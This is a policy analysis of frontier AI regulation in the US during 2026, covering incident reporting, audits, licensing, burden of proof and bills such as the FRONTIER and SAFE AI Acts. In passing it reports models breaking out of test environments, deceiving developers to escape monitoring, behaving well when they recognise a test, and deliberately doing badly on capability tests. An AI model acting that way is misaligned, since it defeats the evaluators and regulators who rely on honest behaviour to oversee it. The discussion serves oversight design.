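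California's law passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, so its first year offers only limited evidence. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, call the approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They consider it a critical first step, but say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Among other questions, the state still has to settle how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

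The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows a problem with incident reports, because it isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Its definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

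The public can't check what companies have reported, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether SB 53 has given the state much information it would otherwise have missed.

### Who should write the standard

After the summer's incidents, more people wanted the government to set the rules. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that the companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether developers were keeping their own commitments.

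California's government reached a similar view two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier helped design the proposed registry of models. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), developers would have to show that they can shut down their models. They would also have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

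A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August under a 15-day rule or 22 July under a 48-hour rule, and Hugging Face had gone public before either date. A duty to report trouble during training would have helped more, but the rule would need to define carefully what counts as trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of which incidents count, four years after it passed.

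In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, complained in a statement from her office that "companies write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". The revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The best argument for company-written standards is that the companies know more than regulators. They see their models first and can change a safeguard in a week, while an agency might need a year to change a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) examines a closely related choice between principles, which state an aim such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", and rules, which require a particular action, such as testing a model with a named procedure. Rules are easier to follow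 and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording rather than the aim. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies unsure what the law requires and take the regulator more effort to enforce.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that the law start with principles, and that the regulator closely supervise how developers apply them while quickly building up its own expertise. The law could then become more detailed as people learn what works. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

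These assumptions still hold for evaluating a model's abilities, but less so for some other duties. After 2026, a regulator doesn't need more research before requiring a company to check whether its test computers can reach the internet, or to have two people approve access to the weights. It could write those rules now. For evaluations, it could state the aim and ask the developer to justify its method.

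Whether to use principles or rules is also a separate question from who writes them. A government can set a broad aim and leave the method to the company. The level of acceptable risk seems the most important decision to keep from the company, because most of the people who would be harmed are outside it. In the hospital example, a company might reasonably choose the filter, but it's hard to see why it should decide how many extra break-ins hospitals must tolerate.

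The companies would still influence standards set by government. The federal proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised left CAISI to develop the missing evaluation methods later, with the firms it would evaluate. That may be unavoidable while those firms have most of the expertise. Some industry leaders say they still want government to act. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that in 2027 governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in ...", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

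### Limits on the pace of progress

Ordinary safeguards try to make a model safe given its abilities. The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government slow the growth of those abilities. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs companies use to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

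The worry behind this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. If each model helps build a better one sooner, the time for testing and adding safeguards shrinks with every generation. A company could pass every test on its current model and still be unprepared for the next.

A limit on inputs is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't account for better methods. Suppose CAISI let a developer triple its training compute each year. If better methods also made each operation three times as effective, effective compute would grow ninefold. To hold that growth to threefold, CAISI would have to allow no increase in training compute. It would also have to revise the limit whenever methods began to improve faster.

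A bound on capabilities avoids this problem but is harder to enforce. One possible measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Suppose a developer has a model that manages eight-hour tasks on 1 January, and CAISI allows this length to double every six months. In April, the developer finishes a model that manages 30-hour tasks. It can't undo the training, so it would have to keep the model secured and unused until the limit reached 30 hours, around the middle of December. Meanwhile, the weights would be a tempting target for thieves, and the developer would have a good reason to make its next model do badly on the test.

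Rules that require human oversight also need to define it. If AI agents propose 1,000 changes to a training system each day and one employee reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, each change gets about 29 seconds. The employee is technically in charge, but the oversight is hardly meaningful. A better rule might require human approval for a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run or changing the system that monitors the agents, and give the reviewer enough time and information to refuse.

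California may try more specific limits. The state's November recommendations include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and a duty to disclose how much computing power goes into automating AI research. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two mechanisms that would start in April 2027. They support the bill because they want AI development to slow down, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors.

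The first mechanism limits the share of a very large developer's computing power that can go to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. If a company uses 80% of its chips for research and the law caps this at 50%, its research computing immediately falls by three-eighths. But if its number of chips doubles every year, research computing returns to its old level after about eight months. A fixed cap therefore delays the growth of research computing but doesn't lower the growth rate, unless the state keeps reducing the permitted share.

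The second mechanism is a waiting period after any change to a model's weights. During that time, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to customers or use it for safety and security work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. This targets the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and gives testers time to examine the model before it helps build its successor. Customers could therefore get a new model before the company could use it to automate frontier research. That order makes sense if automated research is the main danger, but not if the main danger is misuse by customers, so the waiting period couldn't replace a safety review before release.

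## Audits and the expertise regulators need

Safeguards and limits like these depend on someone outside the company being able to check them. People tend to call any such check an audit, but the word can refer to three different jobs.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating a model | What the model can do, and how easily testers defeat its filters | The model, computing power and skilled testers | Whether the company keeps its promises |
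| Auditing a company's procedures | Whether staff ran the promised tests, and what managers did with the results | Internal records and interviews with staff | A danger that nobody in the company has noticed |
| Inspecting a site | Whether test computers can reach the internet, and who can copy the weights | Entry to buildings, computer systems and their logs | The model's abilities, and anything that changes after the visit |

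Uncovering the problems of 2026 called for inspecting systems, interviewing staff and testing models. An inspector who traced the network settings could have found that Anthropic's test computers had a route to the internet. An auditor who interviewed OpenAI's staff in June might have heard about the unauthorised activity that one team had seen in late May. Neither would have discovered that Claude Mythos Preview could find an attack on HAWK without having the model work on the problem.

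### How much an outsider gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, a tester sends the model queries and reads its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester study the weights and internal activity directly, and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including its code, training data and documentation, and the company's own test results.

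Suppose a model refuses to answer questions about making a virus. A black-box tester can only try to get around the refusal with clever wording, while a white-box tester can train the refusals away, often cheaply, and see whether the knowledge is still there. A thief who stole the weights could do the same, so a regulator worried about theft needs to know the result.

Companies worry that giving auditors white-box access will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections. For example, auditors could run their analysis through a restricted connection that doesn't let them copy the weights, or could work on the company's premises.

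Auditors may learn more from a developer's internal records than from another week with the model. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents. If each incident were confined to a single run, an outsider who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. An auditor with the right to search all the records, and the software to do it, could have found all three.

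The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company could make auditors read material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. For the largest developers, auditors would have to describe any material limits on their access in their reports. This rule is useful because a clean report means little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to show.

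### What a passed test is worth

Models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. This weakens a pass much more than a fail.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 90 of them and passes all the safe ones, so 910 models pass and 10 of those, or 1.1%, are dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 45 of the other 50, so 955 models pass and 55 of those, or 5.8%, are dangerous. A pass still lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 5.8%, but the remaining risk is about five times what a regulator would expect if they believed the test still caught 90% of dangerous models. In both cases, every model that fails is dangerous.

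A regulator shouldn't grant permission on test scores alone. Records of how the model behaved in the company's everyday work are a useful supplement, because the model is less likely to classify that work as a test.

### Who does the checking

American proposals in late 2026 offered three arrangements. The details in the middle column of the table come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Government evaluators inside companies | Licensed private organisations | Auditors hired voluntarily |
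| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | White House accord |
| Independence | Strong from the company, weaker from the politicians in office | Moderate, because the government licenses the organisation but the company chooses it | Weak, because the company chooses the auditor and sets the terms |
| Skill | Limited by government pay | Possibly high, but few suitable organisations exist | The same |
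| Speed | Slow to set up, then quick | Slow to set up, then a report at least every six months | Quick to start, with no date for finishing |
| Secrecy | One agency holds several rivals' secrets | Private staff see the secrets, and the public gets a redacted report | The company keeps most of the control |

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs gives the SAFE AI Act's full name as the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Its evaluators would be inside the companies every day, so they could see a warning sign without waiting for an annual audit.

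*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing teams of federal examiners at AI companies, and compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

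The small number of frontier developers makes government-run assessments more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and says that such assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Twenty people at each company would make a staff of only 100, though they would need to be very good.

But government evaluators aren't automatically independent. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally. CAISI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A White House that wanted to help one company or punish another could pressure the evaluators. A fixed term for the agency's head and a duty to publish the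 evaluators' findings would make that harder.

### Licensed private assessors

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The difference matters because a company that promises very little in its framework can easily pass the first check.

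The organisation would send its report to the under secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether it thought the fixes were adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

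The bill would protect these organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, because one mistake could bankrupt a small non-profit. But assessors with so little to fear from lawsuits need another reason to be careful. The bill would therefore require the under secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. That could encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for a regulator to pick out the serious ones.

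The arrangement would also take a long time to start. If the July text had become law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until 30 June to write the rules for licensing assessors. If the first organisation got its licence three months later, existing developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire a licensed assessor, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. By then developers would have replaced their models several times. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is shorter.

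Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it would also use such organisations. In September, he had called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising ideas (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues say the government wouldn't do the testing itself under the Act, but a private monitor could still work inside a company if the company's licence required it.

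The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version of the same economic development bill doesn't include the requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

### The White House accord

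On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: a company would have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

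The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It first had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

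The accord calls for hiring an auditor within about three months, which is much faster than anything in the bills. It also sensibly gives the auditor a route to the board, past the managers who want to launch the product. But a company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow question, and keep the findings private without breaking the agreement. ARI (2026) and its allies argued in a letter to the Senate two weeks before the signing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory as well as independent.

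### Who chooses and pays the auditor

There is good evidence on audits from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers had others measure the same kind of pollution and found that 59% did.

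Researchers changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

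Auditing an AI company is much harder than measuring smoke, and a second team might disagree with the first in good faith. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, the July FRONTIER Act includes only some of these protections. It forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit, and it would let the under secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an assessor's findings. But the developer would still choose its own auditor. Letting the regulator choose would take little work, because there are so few companies to assign.

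### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency can't hire enough engineers to check every part itself. Delegation is also the most tempting arrangement for AI, since so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

It failed badly on Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a flight control system called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

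During development, Boeing had increased the maximum amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers didn't fully understand the change. Meanwhile, the FAA had delegated more and more of the approval work to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that carried out delegated tasks, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

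A US House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

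These Boeing employees had plenty of skill but lacked independence, because the company decided their pay and promotions. An AI evaluator from a separate organisation is more independent, but not by much if one developer provides most of that organisation's income.

The change to MCAS should also worry anyone who licenses models. An assessor can assess a model well in March and know nothing about the version customers use in June. The July FRONTIER Act would require a new report within seven days of an assessor determining that its earlier finding no longer held. But the assessor first has to hear about the change, so developers need a duty to report it.

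Congress tightened the aviation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and must review the manufacturer's assumptions about a new safety-critical feature before it delegates work on that feature. Under the same principle, an AI regulator could delegate little at first, because so much is new. A company's own staff could reasonably certify that two people approve every access to the weights, but they shouldn't certify that a new kind of model is safe to release.

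### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does much more of its own inspection. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They live nearby, have offices at the plant, and can enter almost any part of it unannounced. The NRC limits how long they stay at one site, traditionally to seven years, to keep them from getting too friendly with the people they inspect.

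Nuclear plants pay for their own inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. In recent years, these fees have included an annual charge of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor. Unlike a company that hires an auditor, a plant can't refuse to pay because it dislikes a finding, and an inspector's salary doesn't depend on keeping the plant happy.

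Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years with resident inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the operator had strongly influenced that decision.

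Even a well-funded inspector can miss things, and an agency can still give in to a company. The nuclear model does solve the problem of access, since inspectors don't need to negotiate visits. Nuclear inspectors can't see through a reactor lid, but inspectors of AI companies would find many of the relevant facts in computer logs, which software can search every night.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

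The most detailed public example of an outside review of a frontier developer comes from METR. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given METR access to their models at no charge. METR also works with the UK's AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

METR's reviews of Anthropic started with the company's written arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, which addressed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible. METR said at the time that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

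Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company they review. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Some of the other evidence wasn't public, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

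METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It has since covered the subject again in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The May review is a good example of what an audit is for. An outsider who had seen nonpublic information challenged the company on a question directly relevant to how much time there is for safety work.

But readers can't judge the dispute very well, because they can't see the internal tests and monitoring data that Anthropic's report relied on. Publishing this material might help competitors, so a regulator could reasonably agree to keep it private. The public would still have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for future access. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that went against it, but a company with more to hide wouldn't have volunteered for one.

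A law could keep parts of an assessment secret without leaving regulators dependent on the public version. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could read the unredacted assessment and its supporting material, and decide whether a redaction in the public version went too far. This helps only if someone in the under secretary's office can understand the material.

### Staff and money

The UK's AISI is the best-resourced of the three main government bodies. In 2025 it had about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised research jobs at up to £145,000. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and policy officials, and the office does much besides testing frontier models. Its contract specialists started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances in 2024.

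The US body began with much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. At $300,000 a person for salary, benefits and overheads, that would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic typically advertised research engineer jobs that year at more than $300,000, excluding company shares.

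These figures are a year or two old, and the incidents of 2026 may have increased some budgets, but the gap is so large that the exact numbers hardly matter. A developer in the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. That is more than 300 times CAISI's $10 million and nearly 40 times AISI's budget. In the 1 March example, $10 million would rent the company's 100,000 chips for 50 hours.

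Checking a model costs far less than building one, so a regulator doesn't need to match this spending. AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows what a government team can do with good staff and early access. But the regulator needs people who can tell when a company's test is badly designed, and developers want to hire the same people. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) observes that lawmakers who want to require audits are still learning what evaluators do.

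### Paying for expertise

Higher pay is the simplest remedy. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale because they compete with Wall Street for staff. Paying 100 AI evaluators an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than 5% of what the company in the 1 March example spends on chips for a single training run. Other civil servants may resent the higher pay, but the expense seems worth it for a regulator that can do its job.

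Some people will also accept less money for interesting work and a chance to protect the public. They are less likely to stay if they spend much of their time waiting for computing power or security clearance, so a regulator should fix those delays.

Secondment, in which an expert joins the regulator for a year or two and then returns to their employer, brings in skills faster. It works well with universities and national laboratories, but with AI companies it creates a conflict of interest. An engineer who plans to return to OpenAI might go easy on OpenAI, or learn Anthropic's secrets during an inspection.

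The usual way to handle conflicts of interest among staff seconded from companies is to keep them off cases that involve their employer or its competitors. There are only about five frontier developers, so this rule would bar an engineer seconded from one of them from nearly every case. Secondees could still build testing software or train permanent staff, as long as the regulator paid their salary and they saw no confidential files. The main US programme for exchanging staff with outside organisations, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities and many non-profits but excludes ordinary companies.

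Permanent staff have a milder version of the same problem, since many will hope to work for a developer one day. A ban on joining a company they have recently inspected would help, but if it is too long, good candidates won't take the job. One year might be a reasonable compromise, perhaps with higher pay to make up for it.

Licence fees could cover the regulator's full cost. If it cost $100 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.6% of $3.3 billion. The July FRONTIER Act would charge fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers, so taxpayers would have to fund the staff who read the audits.

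Relying on fees is risky when so few companies pay them. If one of the five stopped developing frontier models, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income or have to charge the others a quarter more. It might also hesitate to refuse a licence to a company that funds its salaries. Congress reduces this danger in nuclear regulation by setting the NRC's budget before the agency calculates the fees needed to recover it. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement and keep a reserve to cover a year's costs if a large developer left.

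## How a licence is granted, refused or withdrawn

Even with good staff and honest audits, a regulator has to decide whether to grant a licence. Two laws that both require approval can treat the same model differently. One may require the developer to prove that the model is safe, while the other requires the government to prove that it is dangerous. The laws may also differ on whether an unanswered application counts as approved.

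### Who has to prove what

When evaluators are unsure whether a frontier model is safe, as they often will be, the licensing decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a hypothetical set of 100 applications, the evidence might show clearly that 80 models are safe and two are dangerous, but leave competent people divided over the other 18. The regulator would refuse 20 models if developers had to prove safety, but only two if it had to prove danger. The uncertain group will be large for as long as tests remain poor.

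When the government carries the burden of proof, it can fail to ban even a known hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. American drug law instead puts the burden on the manufacturer, which must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

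A developer can't prove that no user will ever do harm with its model, so a strict burden of proof on the developer could amount to a ban. A fairer rule might require the developer to submit a safety case, and require a regulator that refuses a licence to say which step of the argument failed and what evidence would fix it.

### How much risk to accept

The burden of proof has little effect until the law defines what someone has to prove. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines the level of risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

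Weighing expected benefits against expected damage can permit very large risks. A model with $300 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion. A fixed limit on risk, such as a 0.1% chance of a disaster of that size, would stop it. But a fixed limit ignores benefits, so it would treat a model that cures diseases the same as one that writes advertisements.

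A regulator could also compare the model with what is already available. If a rival's open-weight model gives attackers the same help, refusing to license a new one prevents little harm. But a regulator that used only this test would have to accept every small increase in danger, and together these could add up to a large one.

Under the July text, independent verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer reaches the acceptable level, but a developer that falls short could still release its model. The government could stop a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A model whose risks outweigh its benefits could therefore stay on sale if nobody could show that disaster was imminent.

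### What silence means

Under a 1938 American law, an application for a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate. As each deadline approached, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She had still not approved it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

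The United States had 17 known cases, some of them from tablets the company had given doctors as experimental supplies before it had approval. AI developers also give selected users early access, so a release licence would need to specify how many users a trial can have before it counts as a release.

Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States if the FDA did nothing, so a busy reviewer could let a dangerous product through. That year Congress changed the law, and a company must now wait for the FDA to approve its drug, however long that takes. The danger of this rule is that the regulator faces no penalty for being slow.

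Automatic approval when the regulator misses a deadline would be a bad choice for open-weight models, because nobody could correct a mistaken approval after the weights were released. For a model on the company's own servers, a missed deadline could lead to partial approval, such as permission to serve a limited number of identified customers. The regulator could also extend the deadline once, with written reasons, if a test turned up something strange.

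### One decision or several

With a single-stage licence, the regulator makes the whole decision at one point, usually just before release. Drug approval has several stages. A company that wants to test a drug on people files an application with the FDA and can start 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. It typically tries the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, then on as many as several thousand. After these trials, it applies for permission to sell the drug. Each stage exposes more people than the last and produces the evidence for deciding whether to continue.

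Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's 2024 paper on an "FDA for AI" defines approval regulation as a system in which the government sets a minimum amount of testing and bases the licensing decision at least partly on the results. By that definition, an agency that grants licences based only on a company's promises isn't running approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell expect officials to learn from lighter AI regulation, and from better tests, before they could make such a system work.

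ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed three separate licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The operator of a large data centre would need a compute licence. A developer would need a training licence before training a frontier model. Anyone who wanted to build an application that greatly increased an approved model's abilities would need an application licence. A company that turned a licensed chatbot into an agent much better at hacking, for example, would have to apply again, a case that single-stage schemes tend to miss.

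Several review stages can catch more dangerous models than one, but the gain may be small if they make the same mistakes, so they need to examine different things. Three reviews that each caught 30% of dangerous models would together catch about 66% if their mistakes were independent, but little more than 30% if all three relied on the same test and the model could recognise it.

Extra stages need not add much delay. In the 1 March example, the regulator could study early versions of the model during the 90-day run and have only the final tests left to do by 29 May.

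### Five American proposals

The proposals before Congress differ more in who must act to stop a model than in their assumptions about how dangerous AI is. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Trahan's revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but details may have changed.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who has to make the case | Start |
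| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Any release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer, since it needs approval | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary | Emergency orders on enactment |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer on standards, apparently the Secretary in an emergency | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
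| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal court | The Commerce Department | Not reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Any release of a model above the compute threshold | The Energy Department runs the tests | The developer must take part, but nobody has to prove the model safe | Testing programme within 90 days of enactment |

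Only the MONITOR Act is plainly a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act draft comes close, because models would have to meet government standards. One of its sponsors, Republican Celeste Maloy, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used, which puts at least some of the burden on the developer.

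Biometric Update reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make deployment conditional on compliance with a testing programme, with steep daily fines. The bill sets the minimum fine at $1 million a day. To comply, a developer would have to submit the model and any information the Energy Department asks for. But the bill has no pass mark, so the developer could still release the model after an alarming result. The department would also have to plan a permanent system of oversight, and could propose a real licence in that plan.

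Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a developer may go ahead unless the government stops it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the trigger in Anthropic's draft is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The Hugging Face break-in did much less damage, so officials would have had to argue that the model might soon do something far worse.

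The Senate leadership may produce a sixth set of terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar that would let the government block certain models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

### Official first or court first

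The sharpest disagreement is over whether a judge should rule before or after the government stops a model. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce acts first. Suppose the company in the 1 March example finishes training on 29 May, and the Secretary serves it with a provisional order on 1 June forbidding any use of the model. The timetable would run like this:

- By 11 June the company can ask for a hearing. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
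- By 11 July, if the company applied on the last day, the Secretary must rule.
- On 16 July the provisional order expires. The Secretary has had five days since the ruling to issue a final order.
- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the Secretary hasn't ruled on the hearing by 16 July, no final order is possible, the company can use its model, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. This gives officials a strong incentive to rule on time.

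Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. They could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is hard for a company to show in a technical dispute.

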